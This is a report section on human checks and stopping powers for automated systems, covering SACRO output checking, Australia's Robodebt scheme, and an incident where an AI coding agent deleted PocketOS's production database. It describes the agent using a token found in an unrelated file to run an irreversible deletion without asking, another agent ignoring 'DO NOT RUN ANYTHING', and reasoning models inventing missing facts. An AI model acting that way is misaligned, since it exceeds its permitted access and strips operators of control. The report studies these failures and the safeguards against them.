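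How often it happens is unclear. Ritchie finds very little evidence either way for research environments and expects problems mostly within a single project, because different researchers divide the data in too many ways for their tables to match. This is reassuring about tables from different projects, but the hepatitis tables come from the same project and were published in a single paper.

This gap matters for staffing because SACRO's statement lets an environment drop from two checkers to one, as long as a person checks every result. Suppose each checker independently misses one differencing problem in ten. Two checkers would miss one in a hundred, but one checker with ACRO would miss one in ten, because ACRO doesn't check for differencing. An environment that drops the second checker should still use one for projects that release many similar tables. It could also raise the threshold.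 Ritchie describes a case in which a researcher had a great many tables, so his checkers doubled the minimum from 10 to 20 and then reviewed his program instead of every table.

Members of the public who discussed SACRO worried that checkers might concentrate less once they see a green report. They wanted training to take this into account.

### Does it work?

Ritchie's guide puts routine requests at 90% of the total, exceptions at 9% and new kinds of statistics at 1%. If a tool can deal with most of the routine requests, staff will have much more time for everything else.

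The evidence that it does so safely is weaker. Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish research environment, ran SACRO on past projects, using the original code and the files that researchers had asked to release. It compared the tool's findings with those of human checkers and concluded that SACRO was as accurate as a person. Smith and colleagues do not report how many results were tested, how many disagreements there were or how many disclosures were missed, so the case study is encouraging but hard to weigh. As in record matching, past human decisions are also an imperfect standard, because the checker and the tool may have missed the same disclosures.

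Neither Smith and colleagues nor Preen and colleagues measured the time saved. Smith and colleagues left that to a follow-up group, along with whether instant feedback leads to fewer rejected requests.

Larger trials came later. DARE UK, the programme that funded SACRO, ran six pilot projects in more than ten environments for 13 months from February 2025. DARE UK's *SOAR* describes the pilot at the ONS, which explored how semi-automated checking might make the ONS's service more efficient while keeping it secure. The UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* describes a separate evaluation, due to finish in October 2026, of whether such tools can speed up checking without weakening security.

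Speed is easier to measure than safety. To measure safety, an environment could plant known disclosures among ordinary requests, including pairs of tables like the two from the kidney study, and count how many get past two people and how many get past one person using the tool.

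## Robodebt: a data-matching system that lost its human check

In the scheme Australians call Robodebt, the country's welfare agency matched tax records with benefit records between July 2015 and November 2019. If someone didn't reply to a letter, the agency claimed money from them. ACRO has the opposite default, keeping tables inside the research environment until a person releases them.

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later reconstructed what happened. The Department of Human Services ("the agency" below) ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy.

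### How averaging creates a debt

A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office knew only the total an employer had paid them over a longer period, which could be the whole financial year. The agency divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose the job and claim benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings while on benefit. If the employer gave the whole year as the period of employment, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, this example assumes that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

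| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings | Benefit due on actual earnings | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | No claim | No claim |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$50 |

The agency would conclude that it had overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. It would then add the scheme's 10% penalty and demand A$6,435 from a person who owes nothing.

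Both records in this example are accurate. If the employer had given the real dates of the job, the same calculation would have put all the money in the first half of the year and found no debt. Averaging is safe only for people with steady pay throughout the period. An expert who reported to the Commission explains in The Conversation that many people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady pay. Averaging is a particular problem for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

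### The missing officer

The agency had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year it picked out the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and gave each one to a compliance officer. The officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information before the agency decided whether to claim a debt.

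Robodebt removed that investigation. The agency planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the old pace. The agency sent recipients an income figure and told them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't explain it, the system averaged the figure and raised a debt. Some people confirmed the figure because it was their correct income for the year. The system averaged their earnings too, without warning them.

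Recipients now had to prove a debt wrong, whereas before the agency had to find evidence for it. This could mean producing payslips up to five years old, although the agency's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Staff designing the letters also left out the compliance team's phone number to make people reply online.

If a person didn't respond under the old process, an officer could still ask the employer, but under Robodebt the agency raised a debt. It had good reason to expect that many people wouldn't respond, since only about 40% of people in its 2015 pilots had made contact. Many letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017 the agency had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. It had been sending out 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers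 used to review in a year.

The Commission concluded that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

### What officials did with the legal doubts

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the policy department warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required assessments to use actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 repeated that the law would need to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, the draft Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging or legal risk. It stated that no legislation was required and falsely claimed that the way income was assessed would stay the same. The Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely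 involved could have believed the legal problem had gone away.

By January 2017 the press was reporting widely on wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, began asking whether averaging was legal. The policy department obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. Officials gave the Ombudsman this advice but not the 2014 warning. When he pressed for earlier advice, they handed it over but falsely said the agency had since changed its process. He was independent but relied heavily on what the departments told him, and his April 2017 report endorsed the system's rules. Ministers then used the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

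Other warnings came from the tribunal that hears welfare appeals. Several of its members set debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The agency corrected those cases, didn't appeal, and went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 a law firm told the policy department in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department didn't have the draft finalised or act on it.

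The delay affected many people. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show about 1.15 million reviews over the online phases of the scheme. Roughly four-fifths of them date from early 2017 or later, by which time, in the Commission's view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent.

### The Amato order and the cost

The scheme continued until the courts stopped it. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging had no legal basis. The agency recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

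The second case concerned Deanna Amato, from whom the agency had demanded A$2,754 based on her averaged income. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, the agency sent its letters to an old address, added a penalty when she didn't answer and then seized her tax refund. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, also concluded that an average couldn't establish a debt without evidence of steady earnings, and the government conceded the case.

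On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made an order, agreed by both sides, that the demand was invalid. According to the order, quoted in Information Age, the conclusion that Amato owed a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". Mondaq reports that she received her legal costs and A$92.06 in interest. Eight days before the order, the government had announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone.

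This was a stop rather than a hold, and it came more than four years late. Many harmful systems are never stopped. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 AI incidents.

In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The New Daily (2023) reported that Bill Shorten, then the minister responsible, put the number of victims at 433,000.

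The government settled a class action in November 2020, and claimants received about A$112 million in 2022. They appealed in 2024, relying on new evidence from the Royal Commission. Beach (2026) approved a new settlement of A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Of this, A$475 million is compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

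### What the inquiry asked for and what has changed

The Royal Commission criticised ministers, senior officials, government lawyers and the Ombudsman's office. Two of its recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for them. It said people should have a clear route to a review, departments should explain in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems.

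These measures would have exposed averaging much sooner, because any outside expert could have read the rule and compared it with the statute. But a right to review helps only after the decision, and many recipients never saw the letter. Neither recommendation explicitly requires a system to wait for a person before it makes a harmful decision.

In November 2023 the government accepted all the formal recommendations, some only in principle, and promised the legal framework. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Meanwhile, Parliament has authorised automated decisions one law at a time. In a consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances, some with detailed safeguards and others with none.

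There has been some progress. The tax office and the welfare agency now have outside legal advice on their main exchanges of income data with each other. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) also tells departments that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. That would force officials to raise the question they left out of the Cabinet proposal in 2015.

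The general framework doesn't exist yet. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney MP (2026), an independent, introduced her own *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* to create one. The government was still consulting and seemed unlikely to support her bill. Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging had helped prompt the 2018 legal advice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney is sceptical about the reforms as a whole, arguing that they protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes.

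### Would a reviewer have caught it?

An officer with the old powers would probably have cleared the person in the worked example, because the employer's pay records would have shown that the job ended halfway through the year.

Putting just any person back into the process would not necessarily have been enough. The agency ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, which the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts as its first phase. Staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient didn't respond. Later, the online system worked so badly that the agency had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff, and averaging continued. A reviewer told to average would check that 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000 and approve the debt of A$5,850. The debt would still be unlawful, but a person's approval would make it look better supported.

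The reviewer therefore needs the authority to reject the method as well as correct the arithmetic. Tribunal members had this authority and used it, but each decision cleared only one person, and the agency went on averaging. Someone must also be able to suspend every case that depends on the disputed method until the legal question is resolved.

Giving every reviewer that power could let one officer's reading of the law halt a national programme, or give people in identical circumstances different results depending on who opened their file. It would be better to let any officer pause a case and refer the legal question to a named official, such as the agency's chief counsel, who would have to answer by a fixed date and could suspend the method.

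Some of the Commission's other recommendations would help to build this. It recommended that staff bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials, and that they finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. It also recommended that they not collect a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection. Under the three-month rule, someone would have had to finalise the August 2018 draft, or explain in writing why they had shelved it, about a year before the scheme ended.

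But a senior official may also want the scheme to continue. The departments had their first legal warning before Robodebt began, so better internal referral might only have led to more ignored warnings. At least one person outside the department that depends on the savings should have the power to suspend the method and be able to see all the department's legal advice.

An April 2026 opinion piece in The New Daily claims that people in Australia who challenge certain new automated assessments can't get a human decision, because a reviewer can only order the system to assess them again. If that is right, these reviewers have even less authority than the tribunal members who set aside Robodebt debts.

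### A queue that may not reject anyone

A humanitarian aid project has adopted a stricter rule, under which its software may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes the project's model, which helps decide which households should receive aid first when there isn't enough for everyone. The model ranks households, predicts outcomes and plans within a budget. A person sets the weights behind the ranking, can veto it and makes the decisions.

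A similar rule for Robodebt would have let the system list discrepancies but not raise debts, which is close to what the agency did before 2015. It would have protected people who never received a letter, because their cases would have stayed in the queue when they didn't reply. But averaging would still have been unlawful, and a reviewer who had to use it would still have produced false debts. Nowak's design partly addresses this by giving people control of the weights as well as the individual decisions.

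The rule has a weakness when money is short. If 1,000 households need help and the budget covers 300, a reviewer who works down from the top may never reach the other 700. Those households would go without help because of their ranking, even though the software rejected nobody. Reviewers should therefore also examine some households from the bottom of the queue, where ranking mistakes do the most harm and people are least likely to notice them.

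Nowak tested the model on a synthetic population and has not trained it on real data, so it is too early to know how the rule works in practice. A debt system could apply the rule more easily than an aid programme, because a welfare agency can leave a doubtful discrepancy in the queue without depriving anyone of food. The Commission thought the 20,000 or so files the agency already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money owed, so leaving the rest alone might have cost the government fairly little.

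## A deleted company database, and whether AI agents stop to ask

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small American software company, in nine seconds. While officials had more than four years to stop Robodebt, nobody could have intervened that quickly, so only a hold beforehand could have prevented the deletion.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The company was using Cursor, a code editor with an agent that writes programs and runs commands. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic.

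### Friday afternoon

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours after the deletion. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version of its system for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, roughly a login that didn't fit the system it was meant for. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.

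To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for deletions too. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume.

The volume held both the live production database that customers relied on and its backups. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

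Reports differ on what the agent was doing. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging, and his account is better evidence about the task because the system was his company's. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is consistent with Crane's. He writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it was trying to fix something unrelated. TechSpot is still right that the agent had access to live infrastructure, because the token also worked on production.

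Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS lost. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", which matches Crane's first statement. But on 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab also writes that the customer was running again "with all their data". The data were therefore missing for about three days, and the lasting damage was the disruption to the rental firms.

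Abdelwahab doesn't explain exactly how Railway recovered the database. He says that Railway keeps off-site copies of all customers' data for disasters, and that the deletion made PocketOS's own backups "look unavailable". Crane could not have counted on either. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

### Where a hold could have come from

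Between the agent's plan and the loss of the data there were five places for a hold.

| Possible hold | Did it exist? | Why it didn't prevent the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The model's judgement | The agent was able to ask | It ran the command without asking |
| Written instructions | Yes, from both Cursor and PocketOS | Nothing checked the command against them |
| Approval gate in the editor | Cursor advertised one | No gate blocked this command |
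| Narrow token | Railway offered several levels | This token covered the whole account |
| Delay at the host | Only in Railway's web dashboard | The agent sent its request another way |

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent cited instructions never to guess and never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. (Git is a program that tracks versions of code.) The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards and a plausible explanation of a mistake may not be the true one. It is more useful as a list of the agent's instructions.

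The second instruction, read literally, didn't cover deleting a volume, because that is not a git command. Better wording might have helped, but an instruction can only make some commands less likely; it can't block them. A language model receives its instructions as text, along with the task, the files it has opened and the results of earlier commands, and uses all of this to produce its next piece of text, which may be a command. If the model produces a deletion command and no other safeguard stops it, the editor runs the command and the host receives a valid request.

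Crane therefore calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Al Mandalawi and colleagues likewise got all their denials right only after they added fixed rules outside the model.

*Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, from the database software company Prisma, links to a July 2025 report of an earlier case involving Replit, a platform for building software with AI. An agent wiped a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. If the freeze exists only as an instruction to the agent, it is no stronger than PocketOS's rules. Prisma also mentions an agent that deleted a cloud database along with its snapshots.

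Prisma's answer is to leave the reset command out of its new version, so an agent can't run it. But an agent that holds a powerful token can still send a deletion request straight to the host.

### A gate in the editor

Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that can stop commands that might "alter or destroy production environments". Cursor also offers a Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading files until the user approves its plan. Crane doesn't say in his statement which settings PocketOS was using, so it isn't clear whether a safeguard failed or was never switched on. When Railway published its explanation, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

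Crane cites an earlier failure, from December 2025, in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. Crane was angry and collecting evidence against Cursor, but a gate with this kind of bug is no better at stopping an agent than a written instruction.

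An approval step in the editor is also hard to design. If it covers every command, people may start approving without reading, but limiting it to dangerous commands means the editor has to recognise them. The PocketOS agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests, and the instruction to delete was inside the message, so a filter that looks for familiar deletion commands could easily miss it. The host is better placed to check, because it has to interpret a request before carrying it out.

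Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would not be enough, because the agent already had the volume's identifier and could presumably have looked up its name. A text message to a person's phone is much stronger, provided the agent can't read the phone's messages.

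Many deletions are supposed to happen without a person. Abdelwahab explains that companies' automated release programs rely on Railway to carry out a valid request at once. If every deletion had to be confirmed by text message, a program that creates a temporary test database each night and removes it each morning would stall until somebody was awake to reply. A host could require confirmation only for volumes that hold production data, but somebody would have to label them correctly.

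### What a token may do

If the token had carried fewer rights, Railway would have refused the request whatever the model produced. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had such a token. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full control and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. A token could cover an account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token could be limited to one environment, such as staging. He concedes that Railway's page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required.

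Both have a point. The levels Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but not what it can do there. PocketOS needed to manage domains, probably for its live service, and a token restricted to the production project might still have been able to delete the production database. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, so Crane's demand for tokens limited by operation as well as by environment is reasonable. Abdelwahab does mention permissions this specific for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

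PocketOS shares the blame. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Crane admits that keeping a production key on the company's computer was a mistake. But when critics said he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (quoted in ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*). The distinction makes little practical difference, because an agent that can read a computer's files can use any working token among them. An organisation should therefore count every such token as part of the agent's access.

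Narrow tokens also have a limit, as the start of the incident shows. The credential mismatch had interrupted the agent's task. A person might then have asked a colleague for the right login, but the agent looked for another way to continue and found one. A refusal from one system therefore protects data only if the agent has no other working credential or treats the refusal as a reason to ask.

### Forty-eight hours to change one's mind

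Railway already delayed deletions made in its web dashboard. It waited 48 hours before removing a volume, and the customer could cancel during that time. An earlier post by Abdelwahab describes the program that calculates when a deletion is due and delays it by default. But Railway immediately carried out deletions requested through its application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send it requests.

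Another customer ran into this gap eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a user asks whether Railway can recover a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard. Railway had documented this behaviour, so it was a design choice. That choice was backwards, because a person using a dashboard is more likely to notice a mistake than a program is.

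After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups. It also promised to make the choice of token clearer. A reply in the support thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms the two-day grace period, and users there are still asking for keys with narrower permissions.

The delay is a suspension, and it reconciles safety with automation fairly well. A release program gets an immediate answer and carries on, while a person can still undo the deletion. But the deletion doesn't need a person's approval, so the data disappear if nobody steps in before the delay ends.

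For PocketOS, 48 hours would have been enough, as Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. Other organisations might not notice in time. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so the 48 hours would have ended on Sunday afternoon. An office that closes for the weekend could return on Monday to find its data gone, and a hospital might not miss an archive of old scans for months. OCHA keeps most deleted files in its backups for 60 days, which would suit rarely used data much better. But a longer delay also means that a hospital takes longer to erase a record when a patient asks it to.

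The reply to a deletion request should also say if the deletion is pending, when it will take effect and how to cancel it. In August 2026 a Railway user, meirelon, saw that a volume was still listed after deleting it, kept repeating the command, and reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't working. Railway had put the deletion in a 48-hour queue and emailed a link for cancelling it. Once told this, meirelon accepted the explanation and withdrew the complaint. An agent could misread the same list and, like the PocketOS agent, look for a stronger way to delete.

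### Do language models know when not to answer?

The remaining safeguard is the model's own judgement. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this, measured how often language models avoid giving a definite answer when they shouldn't give one. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A model counts as abstaining if it asks for the weight, explains what is missing or says that it doesn't know.

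The team combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern recent events, leave out a necessary fact or don't make clear what the user wants. The team tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another model judged whether each response abstained. Its judgments matched human labels for about 88% of a sample, so small differences between the tested models mean little.

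The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made hardly any difference. Versions of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about equally often on average. Models did particularly badly when facts were missing, the situation closest to PocketOS, where the agent lacked information about whether deleting the volume would affect production and could have asked.

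Reasoning models, which companies train to write out intermediate steps before answering, did worse. The two that the team tested abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, their strongest subjects. When the team removed necessary information from maths problems, the models often made up the missing facts and solved the problems anyway.

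The team also varied how long the two models could reason. When one of them, s1, could reason for longer, it answered more ordinary questions correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The team thinks the likely cause is training that rewards definite, checkable answers. In another model series, abstention dropped after the training stage that used such rewards, which supports this explanation. Still, the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models.

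The written reasoning often expressed doubt even when the final answer did not. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. Starting a hold whenever doubt appears in the reasoning could, however, cause unnecessary holds. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted such doubts as abstentions, false alarms rose, especially for a model trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

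They also tried an instruction describing when to abstain. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more needless abstentions, which is a good reason to write such instructions. But the instructions still aren't enforceable, and the team doubts that they fix the models' underlying difficulty with uncertainty.

AbstentionBench is limited as evidence about agents. It tests answers to questions, whereas the PocketOS agent took an action. The models it tested are also all older than Claude Opus 4.6, so the scores may not apply to current systems. A February 2026 preprint is more relevant. Researchers from universities including MIT, Harvard and Stanford gave agents access to file systems, email and other accounts. According to ACS, they saw some agents disclose sensitive information and carry out destructive actions on the system. This confirms that the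 PocketOS deletion was not an isolated case, but it doesn't establish how often such things happen.

### The cost of asking too much

A tool could get perfect recall by holding every request. To detect this, researchers also measure precision, the share of a tool's holds that were justified. Suppose 20 of 100 requests need a hold. A tool that holds all 100 has a recall of 100% but a precision of 20%. A tool that holds ten, nine of them correctly, has a precision of 90% but misses 11 of the 20.

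Paired questions can also catch needless refusals. For their maths and science tests, Kirichenko and colleagues kept each original problem and added a copy without the background needed to solve it. A model has to solve the original and abstain on the copy, so it can't score well by always answering or always refusing. A hospital could test an access tool the same way, using pairs of requests that differ only in whether the consent form covers the study.

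Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high, so the models they tested abstained too little rather than too much. That result may not carry over to daily work, because precision depends on how many requests really need a hold. Take a tool that holds 90% of the requests that need it and 5% of those that don't, and give it 1,000 requests:

| Requests that need a hold | Correct holds | Needless holds | Precision |
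|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | about 15% |

The tool behaves identically in both rows, but in the second, about 85% of its holds waste someone's time, and staff may start to ignore the tool. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm it prevents. Fifty needless questions are a small burden if the tool also prevents nine deletions of a production database, but a large one if it prevents nine misfiled documents.

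In a survey by the security company Rubrik, roughly 86% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders said that agents needed more manual oversight than they saved in efficiency, ACS reports. Rubrik sells security products, so it has an interest in that answer. But a tool that asks too often would add to the oversight people already have to do.

### How often a coding agent asks in practice

In February 2026 Anthropic published data on the real use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The summary *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* adds that the agent asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones.

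| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | The agent seemed slow or stuck | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

These figures show that a coding agent can ask questions regularly and still be useful, but not whether it asks the right ones. They also leave out the times the agent should have paused and didn't. The interruptions offer a rough clue to those missed pauses, because when someone breaks in to supply missing context, the agent was probably working without a fact it could have asked for.

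People are leaving more to the agent. New users let it run every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%, though they also interrupt more often. Among the longest sessions, the time the agent works before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that it has fallen somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because many new users joined and others returned from holiday to more narrowly defined work. In a session without approvals, the editor doesn't pause the agent's actions, so only the model, the token or the host can stop them.

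An agent that asks more often on difficult tasks might not have asked at PocketOS, where the task was routine and only the agent's solution was dangerous. A hold should therefore depend on the agent's next action rather than on how hard the task seems. PocketOS's agent could safely have read files and run tests without asking anyone, as long as any request to delete stored data had to wait for a person to approve it.

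## Whether people use the power to stop or overrule

An approval gate protects data only if its reviewer sometimes refuses, and the power to stop a tool helps only if someone uses it in time. It is hard to measure how often people do either, because nobody records the harm that reviewers prevent. The closest available count comes from AI systems that had already caused harm.

### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems

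Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms kept by a non-profit group. He used 80 incidents to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. The models recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

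| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| The means to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal authority to require its use | 506 | 42% |
| Nobody had built the technology to stop it | 126 | 10% |

A technical cut-off inside the system caused only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies halted their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers imposed the other 34.

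Where a stop was available, someone used it about four times in ten. People can fail to act even when stopping is easy. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts metro station in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use, and he died ten days later.

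In the 506 cases without legal authority, the means of stopping the system existed, but nobody could make the operator use them. This is the easiest gap to close for a hospital that runs its own record-matching tool, because its own rules can give a data steward the authority to suspend the tool, without a new law.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. In 35 incidents with such systems, a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of these the technology was missing. Of those 30 cases, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they provide little evidence about agents that handle data, although the PocketOS deletion looks similar.

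### How far to trust the count

The database records failures, so it probably misses cases where a steward notices a bad merge and pauses the tool before anyone is hurt. The true share of problems that people stop is therefore likely to be higher than 20%. But the count doesn't reflect how quickly people acted. Robodebt counts as stopped because of the Amato order, which came after more than four years.

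The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Much of the disagreement involved operators who could have switched off their own system but had no duty to do so. A coder could count that stop as available, or as absent because nobody could require it, and the models split this way on 273 of the 972 incidents in which no stop occurred. Perez usually counted such stops as available but unused, so the count of 340 is probably too high. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five.

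The split between law and technology is the weakest result. Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 were classified as technical gaps instead, because platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. Perez tested a narrower change, which affected 78 cases and left the legal share at 68% or more. The finding that four in five incidents had no stop doesn't depend on this rule.

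### Seven laws out of forty

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found a binding requirement about stops in only seven: the EU's AI Act, a California law, two instruments from China, two from South Korea and one from Vietnam. The others either didn't mention stopping or had no legal force on the point.

Even the binding rules are often narrow. California's law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. That customer has to stop using the system, but it keeps running everywhere else. An older Korean law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, so it probably wouldn't cover a tool that was releasing patient records.

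Vietnam's law divides duties most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and a government agency can also order a suspension or recall. None of the forty fully specifies when a system may start again or what an operator must preserve during a stop. If the hospital switches off its matching software and loses the log of recent merges, for example, it can't work out which patients' records to separate.

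The survey covers only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, so it leaves out data protection law, under which some regulators can already order an organisation to stop processing personal data. The figure of seven out of forty therefore understates how much law there is on stopping data tools.

### A safeguard that may not work

Lawmakers more often require a person to review a tool's decisions. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), argues that this can make matters worse. Government algorithms have caused numerous injustices, and many policies respond by allowing the algorithms as long as a person has some oversight or control over the final decision. That person becomes the main safeguard, but lawmakers have hardly examined whether people can do the job. If people can't, the policy shields a flawed tool from scrutiny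 without fixing it.

Perez reports that Green studied 41 policies requiring human oversight of algorithms and concluded that they legitimise algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform. Perez also summarises research on automation bias, in which people accept a machine's wrong answer, and algorithm aversion, in which they override a right one. People's attention also fades when they watch a process in which they rarely need to intervene.

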